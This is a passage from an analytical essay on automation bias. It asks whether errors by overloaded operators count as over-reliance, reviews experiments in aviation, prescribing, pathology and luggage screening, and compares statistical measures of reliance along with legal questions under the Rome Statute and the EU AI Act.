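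In criminal law the label may matter even less to the operator. Jovchevski and colleagues write that the lawyer Antonio Coco, in 2023 work on automation bias and individual responsibility for war crimes, examined negligence in connection with weak automation bias. Negligence is often not enough for a conviction. The Rome Statute, which established the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge. An analyst who honestly believed that Lavender had identified a militant might have had neither, whether she skipped the check from habit or for lack of time.

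Under the Rome Statute, military commanders can be responsible for crimes by forces under their control if they should have known about the crimes and did not take reasonable measures to prevent them. But this normally requires a subordinate to have committed a crime. If the analyst lacked the intent required for a crime, her commander may also escape this form of responsibility, even if the commander set a pace that made checking impossible.

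In *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) use Lavender as a case study and want courts to close this gap by recognising "digital subordinates" and "digital co-perpetrators". If a court could treat the system itself as the subordinate, it might be able to convict a commander without deciding whether the analyst was biased or overloaded. That would be convenient, but "subordinate" is an odd term for software, which can neither obey an order nor break the law.

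The distinction between overload and reliance on the machine also matters less when a state is held responsible for an error. Human Rights Watch worries that people who use these systems "may lack or not take the time" to make their own judgment, which covers both overloaded analysts and those who rely on the machine. The state has the same duty to verify targets in both cases, so it can't defend itself by showing which kind of error its analysts made.

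### The EU AI Act

Two articles of the European Union's AI Act divide responsibility between the company that supplies a system and the organisation that uses it. Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". They must also be able to disregard or reverse the system's recommendations.

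This description makes no exception for workload, and it applies even when the operator had no contrary evidence within reach. Someone who approves recommendations automatically because the queue is too long seems to fit it. The Act is therefore closer to the inclusive position than to that of Jovchevski and colleagues, although its drafters probably weren't thinking about this dispute.

Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The list doesn't mention time. A regulator could reasonably treat enough time as part of the necessary support, since even a trained reviewer with full authority to overrule the software can't do much in 72 seconds. But an employer could argue that "support" means technical help.

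The division of duties fits overload errors fairly well. The supplier can warn reviewers about automation bias and make the surgeon's letter easier to find, but the organisation that sets the queue usually decides how many claims they receive. A supplier that has given a good warning may have done its part, even if the warning doesn't help a reviewer who has no time to act on it.

Neither article yet applies to high-risk systems. An amendment postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas such as employment and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that forms part of regulated products such as medical devices, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). The Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes, so it would not apply to Lavender.

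It may not cover the insurer either. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes setting prices and assessing risks for health insurance, and deciding who is eligible for public benefits and healthcare. The list does not clearly include a private insurer's software for paying claims. If a public health authority used the same software to decide which patients qualify for treatment, Article 26 would apply to the reviewer's queue.

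### Causes without blame

People who count overload errors as automation bias can accept almost everything above about responsibility. They can say that the term describes how an error happened and that blame is a separate matter. When a doctor misreads a chart after 30 hours on duty, we can say that tiredness caused the mistake and still blame the hospital. Similarly, the software may have replaced the reviewer's judgment because the insurer gave her too many claims, and we can blame the insurer for that.

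This reply removes one of the main reasons for the exclusion, because if automation bias needn't involve negligence, it isn't unjust to say that an overloaded operator showed it. The reply also fits ordinary usage. Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety researcher, told Democracy Now! in 2026 that people who rubber-stamp an AI's targets do so because of automation bias. She was criticising the idea that a human in the loop makes much difference, and was hardly blaming the person who approves the targets for the deaths.

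In practice the two questions are harder to keep apart. An accident report that gives "automation bias" as the cause is likely to lead to a training course, even if its author meant no criticism of the operator. The term can also suggest that nobody is responsible. The article in JUSTICE lists automation bias among the "technical challenges" of military AI, next to biased data and systems whose workings are hard to explain. A reader could easily conclude that the bias comes with the technology and forget that somebody decided how many targets each analyst would receive.

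A more useful report on the refused operation would record the workload separately. It would state that the reviewer had 400 claims and time to check 80, that she checked none, and that she approved the software's recommendation without opening the file. It would also name the manager who set the quota. People could then disagree about whether to call her error automation bias and still have the information they need to prevent similar errors.

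## Experiments on whether load and reliance produce the same error

The arguments for and against counting overload errors as automation bias involve different ideas about what a heavy workload does to people. Experiments can test those ideas, although they can't determine how to use the term.

Suppose the insurer raises the reviewer's quota from 70 claims a day to 160. She has time to check 80 files a day, and she opened every file when the quota was 70. If the extra work only uses up her time, she will now open 80 files and leave the other 80 closed. She is as careful as before, and her new errors are overload errors. If the extra work makes her rely on the software, she might open only 30 files, as we would expect if workload is a cause of automation bias. The attention benchmark doesn't predict which result will occur, but it can classify the errors in either case. If she opens 30 files,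 80 of the 130 closed ones are due to the workload and 50 to under-checking.

Operators make more mistakes both when they are overloaded and when they rely too much on an aid. To distinguish the two causes, an experiment needs to record what people check, or compare people who use the aid with people who do the same work without it.

### Monitoring with one task or three

Probably the best-known test of load is a 1993 study by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh. Participants had to steer, manage fuel and step in when the automation failed to correct an engine fault, three flying tasks much like those in Bagheri and Jamieson's model. People doing all three tasks caught only 33% of these failures when the automation was equally reliable throughout, but people whose only task was watching the automation caught nearly all of them.

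Three years later, Molloy and Parasuraman made the automation fail just once in a session, which is closer to how people experience real equipment. Again, people were more likely to miss the failure when they had several tasks to do.

These results show that load matters, but the busy participants weren't necessarily overloaded. Another group in the 1993 experiment had the same three tasks, with automation that alternated between high and low reliability, and caught about 82% of the failures. People doing three tasks could therefore catch far more than the 33% that the busy participants caught. If we take 82% as a rough benchmark, workload accounts for at most 18 of the 67 percentage points they missed, and something else accounts for at least 49.

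The benchmark is rough because the two groups had different experiences. Automation that often fails gives people both practice at spotting failures and a reason to look for them. Still, the people who looked more had no extra time to do it. The simplest explanation is that load and steady reliability worked together, so that people with other tasks stopped watching a system that seemed to need little attention.

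### The same work without the aid

Skitka instead kept the work constant and removed the aid for some students. In her simulated flying task, students had to respond to an event about every 40 seconds for 67 minutes while steering continuously. The automated monitor failed to announce six events. Students working without the monitor noticed about 97% of these events, while those using it noticed about 59%, so load alone can't explain the misses.

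Both groups reported equal effort, so although the students with the monitor were doing something differently, they apparently did not feel that they were trying less hard.

The workload caused some errors by itself. On the 88 events for which the monitor worked properly, students without it responded correctly to only about 72 (82%), compared with 83 (94%) for students who had it. The unaided students' score on the six unannounced events looks so much better partly because Skitka counted any response to those six, even a wrong one, as noticing the event. These students were probably better at noticing events than at pressing the right button.

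Students with the monitor did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for students without it. Relying on the monitor was reasonable for someone who wanted a good total score, although it made these particular misses far more common.

The monitor also gave wrong instructions six times. Students followed an average of 3.92 of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six, although they knew that the gauges and map were always accurate. The unaided group can't serve as a comparison here because it had no monitor to follow. To measure how many of these errors load alone would cause, an experimenter has to test an action that people might also take wrongly without advice.

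### Single tasks, harder tasks and tired operators

Automation bias also occurs in single tasks, contrary to the prevailing view among human factors researchers. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, found it mainly where people had to diagnose a problem rather than monitor a system, and where the aid's output was hard to verify. They also warn that few of the studies they reviewed reported a statistical test against a control group. Without one, a mistake made with an aid may be one the person would have made anyway.

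Making the task harder has had mixed effects. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, discuss two earlier examples. In a 2007 experiment by Bailey and Scerbo, people who watched raw numbers and had to remember the critical values for four kinds of reading did worse at monitoring than people who watched gauges with the danger zones marked. In a 2014 study by Goddard and co-workers, family doctors chose prescriptions for imaginary patients. Harder cases lowered their accuracy when they worked without software but did not affect how often they followed the software's wrong advice.

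The doctors' results are good evidence that difficulty and reliance can vary independently. Commission errors did not rise together with ordinary errors, as they should have if difficult cases led to both in the same way.

In 2009 Dietrich Manzey and colleagues found that fatigued operators checked an automated aid's diagnoses more carefully, perhaps because they knew they were tired and tried to make up for it. This is evidence against the idea that people with less mental capacity always let the machine take over. But fatigue reduces what people can do without adding to their workload, so the finding doesn't show that a long queue would make anyone more careful.

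### Three ways to follow wrong advice

Most of these experiments measured people's errors. To learn why people made them, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey recorded which information people checked. In their 2008 experiment, 24 people ran a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. The researchers knew which readings an operator needed to confirm each diagnosis, so they could compare those with the readings each person looked at, much as Moray and Inagaki had proposed.

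Participants generally checked too little. Those who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked least, but many who checked too little did not make that error. Participants who had seen the aid fail during training checked more than the others.

Later experiments complicated this picture, because some people looked at every reading they needed and followed the wrong diagnosis anyway. In 2012 Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch suggested that commission errors can come from three sources:

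- **Incomplete checking:** the operator doesn't look at all the information needed to test the advice.
- **Discounting:** the operator sees information that contradicts the advice but gives it too little weight.
- **Looking without seeing:** the operator looks at the contradicting information but doesn't take in what it means.

The insurer's reviewer might refuse to pay for the operation without ever opening the file. She might read the surgeon's letter but decide that the software must know something the surgeon doesn't. Or she might look over the letter while thinking about the next claim and not realise that the policy covers the operation.

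The insurer's records would show whether she had opened the file, but not whether she had discounted the letter or failed to take it in. Asking her what the letter said might help. Skitka tried to separate these possibilities in three further studies by giving people written scenarios in which the automated and other information were equally prominent. If people still followed the automation, difficulty finding the other information could hardly be the reason.

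As with weak and strong automation bias, load explains incomplete checking better than it explains discounting. It is also a plausible cause of looking without seeing, because a person can have time to open a letter but little attention left to read it.

The process-control task seems to have left people enough time to check the readings. Some participants in the later experiments checked every reading they needed, and in the 2008 study, those who had seen failures in training checked more under the same workload. Errors from skipped readings were therefore mostly reliance errors. Errors by people who checked the readings but missed what they showed are harder to classify, because nobody measured whether these people had enough attention to think about each reading while running the system.

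### Prescribing without a time limit

The e-prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues varied both the quality of the aid and the difficulty of the task. Jovchevski and colleagues use it as their example of weak automation bias. Each medical student worked through nine imaginary patients, each with a list of medicines to prescribe. One medicine on every list was dangerous for that patient, and the students were supposed to leave it out. They could check a standard drug reference at any time.

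The software gave correct alerts for some patients, incorrect alerts for others and none for the rest. The incorrect alerts warned about a safe medicine instead of the dangerous one. Students had been told that the alerts were highly accurate but sometimes wrong, and that they should always double-check.

The lists contained three medicines or eight. For some of the short lists, the computer also interrupted students while they were reading the drug reference and made them calculate a dose. The results were:

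| Task | Prescribed the dangerous medicine: no alerts | Prescribed the dangerous medicine: incorrect alerts | Left out the safe medicine: no alerts | Left out the safe medicine: incorrect alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three medicines | 45.8% | 79.2% | 3.3% | 69.2% |
| Three medicines and an interruption | 54.8% | 79.3% | 6.0% | 59.5% |
| Eight medicines | 48.3% | 75.0% | 12.5% | 64.2% |

The increases of 33.3% and 65.8% the study reports for the simplest task are therefore percentage-point differences. The rate at which students left out the safe medicine rose about twentyfold.

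This design solves the problem with commission errors in Skitka's experiment. Students without alerts can also leave out a safe medicine, so the 3.3% is how often people make that mistake with no bad advice to follow. Nearly all the remaining errors depended on the false alert.

The cause of the omission errors is less clear. Almost half of the students missed the dangerous medicine even without alerts, presumably because many of them didn't know enough or didn't look it up. For students who received incorrect alerts, the false warning about one medicine could also distract them from the danger in another. Some of the extra omission errors may have come from that distraction rather than from trusting the absence of an alert.

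Neither longer lists nor interruptions significantly changed the errors that students made with incorrect alerts. But the students without alerts didn't miss significantly more dangerous medicines on the longer lists either, so the lists may have been too easy to show whether load matters, as Lyell and colleagues acknowledge.

The interruption was also an odd test of reliance, because it could only happen to students who opened the drug reference. The analysis left out those who didn't open it, which removed 36 students from the results without alerts but only four from the results with incorrect alerts.

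In a 2018 paper on the same experiment, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera looked at cognitive load directly. Students found the longer lists significantly more demanding, but those who missed the dangerous medicine reported less load than those who caught it. For the false alerts, reported load did not differ between students who made the error and students who didn't.

This is strong evidence against overload as the main cause of the omission errors. If students had missed the danger because they were struggling to keep up, we would expect them to report more load. It is weaker evidence that feeling relaxed causes errors, because both probably result from not checking. A student who doesn't open the drug reference has an easier time and is also less likely to find the danger.

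A third analysis, *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019), supports that explanation. When students opened the reference, they spent 34% of their time reading it if they had no alerts, 26.6% if they had incorrect alerts and 18.2% if they had correct ones. Students with incorrect alerts were also less likely to look up the dangerous medicine, and those who didn't look it up were more likely to prescribe it.

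Longer lists also reduced the share of time spent on checking, from 33.6% to 19.5%. A typical student took two minutes and 45 seconds on a short list of three medicines and five minutes and 25 seconds on a long list of eight. These figures imply very roughly 55 seconds of checking for the short list, or 18 seconds per medicine, and 63 seconds for the long list, or eight seconds per medicine.

That is close to what we would expect if workload leads people to take shortcuts. The students had no time limit and no other tasks, so they could have spent 18 seconds on each of the eight medicines, which would have added less than a minute and a half. But students seem to have checked less both with and without alerts, so part of this shortcut may have had nothing to do with automation. Oddly, checking less did not produce more omission errors.

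Another 35% of students without alerts, and 46% of those with incorrect alerts, missed the danger despite opening the reference that described it. Since this also happened without alerts, automation can't explain all of these errors. The difference of 11 percentage points better indicates how much the incorrect alerts added, although Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera don't report a test of it. With the false alerts, 45.9% of those who opened the relevant reference still left out the safe medicine.

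Participants could keep checking for as long as they liked, so none of the errors in the experiment came from a lack of time. The experiment shows that people rely too much on an aid when they aren't overloaded, but we can't tell from it what they would have done with too many patients.

### Ten seconds for each image

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images. Each person judged 20 images without AI, then judged the same images two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, a countdown limited them to ten seconds for half of the images. The group first published results from this experiment in 2025.

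The percentage matters because a common form of DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. If a pathologist overestimates and sends a sample with too few, the test may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment. Rosbach and colleagues therefore counted an estimate as correct if it was on the right side of 25%. They counted an error as automation bias if the expert had been right alone but was then wrong when given an incorrect AI estimate.

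This happened in 38 of the 560 judgments people made with the AI, or about 7%. In another 29, the AI's advice turned a wrong answer into a right one. Of the 38 harmful changes, 19 were among the 280 judgments made under the countdown and 19 were among the 280 made without it.

The countdown seemed to make the errors worse. In the 38 cases, experts' estimates were off by an average of 19.4 percentage points without the countdown and 27.8 with it. But Rosbach and colleagues didn't test this difference because they had so few cases. The estimates varied widely, so the 8.4-point gap has a standard error of about six points and could easily be due to chance.

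There is better evidence that people moved further towards the AI's answer when time was short. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its answer), the average rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant difference. Reliance can increase without adding to the number of errors. Suppose an expert first estimates 20% and the AI's estimate is 40%. A score of 0.48 corresponds to a final answer of 29.6%, and a score of 0.54 to one of 30.8%. Both answers are above 25%, so each counts as one error.

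The example also shows that the change in reliance was small. Professional experience seems to have made more difference. Each step up in experience, such as from 5–10 years to 10–15 years, went with a score about 0.06 lower, as much as the countdown added. Only two participants had less than five years' experience, so the figure for beginners is uncertain.

Moving further towards the AI under time pressure may also have been sensible. Without the AI, experts' estimates were off by an average of 13.6 points when they could take their time and 15.3 points under the countdown. Someone who knows that a rushed estimate is less reliable has good reason to give more weight to advice. The shift is a bias only if people move further than the loss of accuracy justifies, and we can't tell from the experiment whether they did.

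The study also had no second round without the AI. Estimates of tumour cells vary a lot, even between experts. Someone who said 24% in the first round might say 27% two weeks later for no particular reason, and if the AI was also above 25%, the change would count as automation bias. Some of the 38 cases are probably changes like this. A countdown would tend to make people's estimates more erratic, so an unaided second round with the same countdown would be an especially useful comparison.

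The ten-second countdown put the experts under time pressure but probably didn't overload them. Pathologists usually make these estimates at a glance, because counting the cells takes too long for routine work, and the experts did only slightly worse with the countdown than without it.

### Searching luggage against the clock

*Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2020) describes a similar test in which people had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-ray images of airport luggage. Some worked alone, some had a very reliable aid and some had a less reliable one.

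When the aid gave its advice before people looked at the image, people did worse under the shorter time limit, with or without an aid. When the advice came after people had looked for themselves, only those without an aid did worse under the shorter limit. Time pressure can therefore cause errors without any automation, and an aid can sometimes prevent them.

The experiments gave no sign that people used a good aid better when rushed. People with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone, so following it more closely should often have improved their results. Yet the shorter time limit never improved overall performance. Rosbach and colleagues cite the study as evidence that people rely less on automation when time is short. That is possible, but people could instead have relied on the aid just as much and made more mistakes of their own.

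By contrast, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, cite several experiments by Stephen Rice and co-workers in which extreme time pressure made people follow automation more. They point out that this can improve performance if the automation is better than the person.

Their own experiment measured how much of each image people inspected. The 45 participants, none of them professional screeners, saw the whole image for a fifth of a second. It then turned grey, and they had either five or ten seconds to uncover it by moving a small window with the mouse. For half of the images, an aid that was right 85% of the time indicated whether the bag contained a gun or knife.

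People with ten seconds detected more weapons than people with five. When a bag contained no weapon, those with five seconds also uncovered less of the bag. We would expect a time limit to matter most for these bags, since people can stop searching once they find a weapon but have to search the whole bag to rule one out. People did worse overall with the aid than without it, which Rieger and colleagues attribute to the aid being only moderately reliable.

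This experiment probably came closest to making a full check impossible. Covering the whole image took about 16 window positions, so someone with five seconds had less than a third of a second for each. They could skip some areas after the first glimpse, but could hardly have studied the whole bag.

Several features of the design make it hard to separate overload from reliance, though. Running out of time counted as saying that there was no weapon, so someone who was still searching when the five seconds ended got the same result as someone who had decided that the bag was safe. Most of the aid's mistakes were also false alarms. It missed only one weapon in every 60 images, so each person had just two chances to make an omission error by trusting the aid when it raised no alarm.

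Rieger and colleagues also excluded three people from the five-second group because, in the second half of the experiment, they either never responded or never uncovered any of the image before deciding. There were good reasons to exclude them from a study of visual search, but here we need to know about people who stop looking when the time is too short.

### When checking everything is impossible

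None of these studies measured how long a proper check takes and then raised the workload until there was far too little time for one, with a matched group doing the same work unaided. We can learn a lot from them about busy or hurried people, but very little about people in the insurer's situation.

A countdown is also a poor substitute for a long queue. Rosbach and colleagues note that pressure in a real pathology laboratory usually comes from the number of cases, not from a timer on each one. With ten seconds for every image, people can't save time on an easy image to spend on a hard one, as the insurer's reviewer can.

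People might react differently to a queue that is too long to finish. Some might identify the riskiest claims and check those thoroughly. Others might stop checking altogether because they can't finish, even though they have time for 80 files. The students who gave each medicine less attention on a long list suggest a third reaction, in which the reviewer opens all 400 files but reads none of them properly.

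A matched group without the software would be difficult to arrange. A reviewer in that group who had checked 80 of her 400 claims would normally leave the other 320 for the next day. To compare her with someone who has the software, the experimenter would have to make her decide all 400, and she would have to guess on most of them. Her guesses would be wrong more often than the software's recommendations, but some would be right on claims the software got wrong.

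## How each answer changes the measured rate of bias

Researchers can report very different rates of automation bias from the same errors, even when they have a good unaided group. The rate depends on which errors they subtract, and that choice usually commits them, intentionally or not, to a view on whether overload errors count as automation bias.

### An invented experiment

Suppose an insurer gives the same claims to four similar groups of reviewers. Two groups have a short queue and two have a queue too long to check fully. In each pair, one group decides without software and the other gets wrong advice on every claim that the researchers score. These error rates are invented:

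| | No software | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Short queue | 5% | 15% |
| Long queue | 25% | 45% |

With the long queue, reviewers follow the wrong advice 45% of the time, which is the raw rate. Unaided reviewers with the same queue get 25% wrong, so the matched difference is 20 percentage points. With the short queue, the difference is 10 points.

The 45% error rate has four parts. Reviewers have a 5% error rate even with a short queue and no software. The long queue alone adds 20 points (25 − 5), and the wrong advice alone adds 10 (15 − 5). The remaining 10 points appear only when reviewers have both the long queue and the wrong advice.

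| Part of the 45% | Points | Counting overload errors | Leaving them out | Using the attention benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5 | No | No | Whatever better checking would have prevented |
| Load alone | 20 | No | No | Whatever better checking would have prevented |
| Aid alone | 10 | Yes | Yes | Whatever better checking would have prevented |
| Load and aid together | 10 | Yes | No | Whatever better checking would have prevented |
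| Total counted | | 20 | 10 | Needs another figure |

The first two positions disagree about whether to count the 10 points in the fourth row. One reason to count these overload errors is that they would not have happened without the software, and one reason to leave them out is that a reasonable queue would also have prevented them. Both claims are true, so a more precise experiment would not settle the dispute.

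Some people on each side would choose a different total. Those who think an unreasonable workload excuses every error made under it would put the rate with the long queue at zero and count only the 10 points measured with the short queue. Someone on the other side might count all 45 points, because a reviewer who would have guessed wrongly without the software may still have used it as a shortcut.

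The split describes groups, so it doesn't show which reviewer made which kind of error. Wrong advice may also help some people, for example by being so odd that they open the file. The software therefore turned a right decision into a wrong one on at least 20% of the claims, and in principle on as many as 45%. The figure could reach 45% only if the wrong advice had led everyone who would have erred alone to decide correctly, which is hard to believe.

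### The raw rate

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions and found that 13 measured over-reliance, meaning that people agreed with incorrect advice. In what they call the traditional view, it doesn't matter whether the person would have been right alone, so someone who starts with the wrong answer, sees the same answer from an AI and keeps it counts as over-relying.

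The raw rate attributes all 45 percentage points to automation bias, which is more than most people who want to count overload errors should accept. The baseline errors and those caused by load alone would have happened without the software. The raw rate also exaggerates the effect of a long queue, because it triples from 15% to 45% while the matched difference only doubles.

The raw rate is still the best guide to how much protection the reviewers provide. If the software wrongly refuses 100 operations, 45 patients are refused whatever we call the errors. An insurer can also calculate this rate from an audit of past claims, without running an experiment.

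A related measure compares people's accuracy when the advice is right with their accuracy when it is wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced readers were right 79.7% of the time with correct suggestions and 19.8% of the time with wrong ones. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

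These gaps are large partly because they combine the harm from wrong advice with the help from right advice. If reviewers with the long queue err in only 5% of cases when the software is right, the gap between right and wrong advice is 40 points. Of those, 20 points come from the software preventing errors that reviewers would have made alone, and the other 20 are the matched difference.

### Correct judgments overturned

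To exclude errors that people would have made anyway, researchers can ask for a decision before showing the advice. They then count negative consultations, in which wrong advice overturns a correct decision. Rosbach and colleagues found a negative consultation rate of 7% among pathologists, and they note that earlier medical studies found rates between 6% and 11%.

Such percentages are hard to compare because they may be shares of different totals. Suppose the insurer's software is wrong on 20% of all claims, and its wrong advice never leads a reviewer to correct a mistake. With the long queue, wrong advice then overturns a correct decision on 20% of the claims where it is given. Those overturned decisions are 4% of all claims, and 27% of the claims with wrong advice that reviewers would have got right alone. The pathologists' 7% is a share of all their judgments with the AI, including those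 where its advice was right and a negative consultation was impossible.

The last of the three percentages is the most informative about people. It is closely related to relative self-reliance, the share of initially correct decisions that people keep when the AI gives them wrong advice. Raees and Papangelis found this measure in nine studies. In the invented experiment, relative self-reliance would be 73% with the long queue and 89% with the short one.

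The net change in accuracy doesn't show how many people the AI misled, because those who corrected themselves offset some of those who were misled. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, found that accuracy fell by 4.8 percentage points after people saw incorrect AI feedback, and by 9.6 points among students. A net fall of 4.8 points could mean that the feedback misled 5% of readers and helped almost nobody, or that it misled 15% and prompted another 10% to correct themselves.

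This method removes different overload errors depending on when people make the first decision. If they make it while facing the long queue, their first answers already include the errors due to load alone, and only the 20 points that involve the software remain. If they decide first at leisure and then again in a rush, only 5% of their first answers are wrong, so the wrong advice and the rush together would seem to overturn at least 40 points of correct decisions. A researcher who reported this as automation bias would unknowingly count the errors due to load alone.

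Negative consultations also suit the position of Jovchevski and colleagues fairly well, because a person who has already reached the right answer had access to some evidence for it. But the method captures strong automation bias and largely misses the weak kind, because a reviewer who has to decide each claim before seeing the software's recommendation can't use it to avoid opening the file. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also points out that we can't infer reliance when a person's first decision agrees with the advice, so the method misses any reliance by a reviewer who first guesses the same wrong answer as the software.

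### Points, ratios and odds

The matched difference avoids both problems because it needs no first decision and subtracts the errors of people with the same load. But whether researchers find that load worsens automation bias depends on how they express the difference.

Wrong advice raises the error rate from 5% to 15% with the short queue and from 25% to 45% with the long queue, so its effect doubles from 10 to 20 percentage points. Many studies instead report odds ratios, where the odds of an error are the chance of making it divided by the chance of avoiding it. Wrong advice multiplies these odds by about 3.4 with the short queue (from 5/95 to 15/85) and by about 2.5 with the long queue (from 25/75 to 45/55). By this measure, wrong advice has less effect on busy reviewers.

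We can also calculate how many errors to expect with the long queue if the effect of the advice had stayed the same. The actual figure is 45%, which is higher than expected on some scales and lower on others:

| How we measure the effect of wrong advice | Short queue | Long queue | Expected errors if the effect had stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points added | 10 | 20 | 35% |
| Share of otherwise correct decisions spoiled | 11% | 27% | 33% |
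| Odds ratio | 3.4 | 2.5 | 53% |
| Ratio of error rates | 3.0 | 1.8 | 75% |

All of these calculations are correct. Percentage points are best for an insurer that wants to know how many more patients will be wrongly refused. The share of decisions spoiled suits a question about psychology better, because it measures how often wrong advice misleads someone who would have been right, but it assumes that wrong advice never helps. The ratio of error rates is the least suitable here, because it can't stay at 3 once unaided reviewers get more than a third of their decisions wrong.

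Ratios are also easy to misread. Rosbach and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which wrong advice from clinical software made an incorrect decision 26% more likely. If that is a relative increase, it adds 1.3 percentage points to an error rate of 5%, but 6.5 percentage points to a rate of 25%.

The choice of measure also matters in the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues. Longer lists barely changed how often false alerts led students to leave out a safe medicine. The matched difference fell much more, from 65.8 to 51.7 percentage points, because students without alerts made more of these errors on long lists. This drop is only about twice its standard error if we treat the four rates as independent, so it is weak evidence that false alerts had less effect on long lists.

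Small experiments can't measure the combined effect well. Researchers would need about 85 independent decisions in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the 20-point matched difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would need about 480 in each of four groups to have the same chance of detecting the 10 points that load and aid produce together.

### What the attention benchmark adds

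The four error rates don't show how well the best possible operator would have done. To estimate that, we also need to know how much checking the workload allowed, as in the example with 120 cases.

Suppose the long queue leaves time to check 60% of the claims properly, and a reviewer can't tell in advance which advice is wrong. At best, she would catch 60% of the wrong recommendations and follow the other 40%, so only 5 of the 45 points would be her shortfall. If she had time to check 80% of the claims, her lowest possible error rate would be 20%, and her shortfall would be 25 points.

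The benchmark can therefore give a rate lower or higher than the matched difference of 20 points. The rate is lower in the first case because the best reviewer with software sensibly follows it on claims she can't check, while an unaided reviewer has to guess and sometimes guesses right. The unaided group is thus a poor substitute for a benchmark when nobody can check everything. The rate is higher in the second case because the unaided reviewers also checked less than they could have, so their 25% error rate includes avoidable errors that had nothing to do with software.

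### Reliance loss and discrimination loss

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, also compare people with the best possible decision-maker, but they measure the difference in results instead of in checks. They start with the reliance level, *γ*, which is how often someone chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from her own:

*γ* = Pr(she chooses the AI's recommendation, given that it differs from hers)

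They then calculate four scores:

- ***R*₀, the rational baseline:** the score from always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is better.
- ***R*, the rational benchmark:** the score of an ideal decision-maker who uses all the information in each case to choose between the two recommendations.
- ***R*ₘ, the mis-reliant benchmark:** the best score possible for someone who follows the AI as often as the real person did, but on the most suitable cases.
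- ***B*, behavioural performance:** the score the real person achieved.

The gap between the ideal and the real person divides into two losses:

reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ₘ) / (*R* − *R*₀)

discrimination loss = (*R*ₘ − *B*) / (*R* − *R*₀)

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong cases. Each is a share of the largest possible gain from combining the person's and the AI's recommendations.

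For example, suppose a doctor and an AI disagree about 100 scans. Each answer is yes or no, so one of them is always right. The AI is right on 80% of the 60 sharp scans, and the doctor is right on 70% of the 40 blurred ones. The doctor follows the AI on 80 scans, of which 55 are sharp and 25 are blurred. The expected results are:

| Strategy | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Always follow the doctor | 40 |
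| Always follow the AI (*R*₀) | 60 |
| Follow the AI on sharp scans and the doctor on blurred ones (*R*) | 76 |
| Follow the AI on all 60 sharp scans and 20 blurred ones (*R*ₘ) | 68 |
| What the doctor did (*B*) | 63 |

Her reliance loss is (76 − 68)/16, or 0.5, and her discrimination loss is (68 − 63)/16, or about 0.31. She relied on the AI too often and missed some chances to use it well.

Separating how often people follow an AI from how well they choose when to follow it can change how we interpret an experiment. Guo and colleagues reanalysed a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law school entrance test questions with an AI's help. Bansal's group had suspected that explanations of the AI's answers led to over-reliance. The reanalysis found that people did follow the AI too often, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following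 it on the wrong questions. The raw rate of following wrong advice could not have distinguished these two problems.

Another reanalysis used data from a task in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better at this than they were that an ideal decision-maker would gain hardly anything from also considering their opinions. Someone who always followed the AI would therefore do almost as well as the ideal decision-maker, despite having the highest possible raw rate of following wrong advice.

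### Where overload would appear

These formulas have no separate term for workload. The ideal decision-maker "perfectly perceives the provided information", no matter how much there is or how little time the real person had to read it.

Suppose the doctor is so rushed that she can't tell sharp scans from blurred ones. She already has her own answers on record, but doesn't know which to trust. The best she can do is follow the AI on all 100 scans and get 60 right. Her reliance loss is then (76 − 60)/16, or 1, and her discrimination loss is zero. By these measures, she is an extreme case of over-reliance, although she made the best choice she had.

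If she instead followed the AI on 60 scans picked at random, she would get only 52 right. Her reliance loss would be zero, because the ideal decision-maker follows the AI equally often, but her discrimination loss would be (76 − 52)/16, or 1.5. The same shortage of time can appear as either loss, and a worse way of coping with it can reduce her reliance loss to zero.

A researcher could correct this by adding another benchmark, *R*ₗ, for the best score possible with the information a competent person could take in under that load. The loss due to load would be (*R* − *R*ₗ)/(*R* − *R*₀), and the person would be responsible only for (*R*ₗ − *B*)/(*R* − *R*₀). For the rushed doctor who always follows the AI, the loss due to load would be 1 and her own loss would be 0. This applies the attention benchmark to results, so someone still has to find out how much a competent person can take in.

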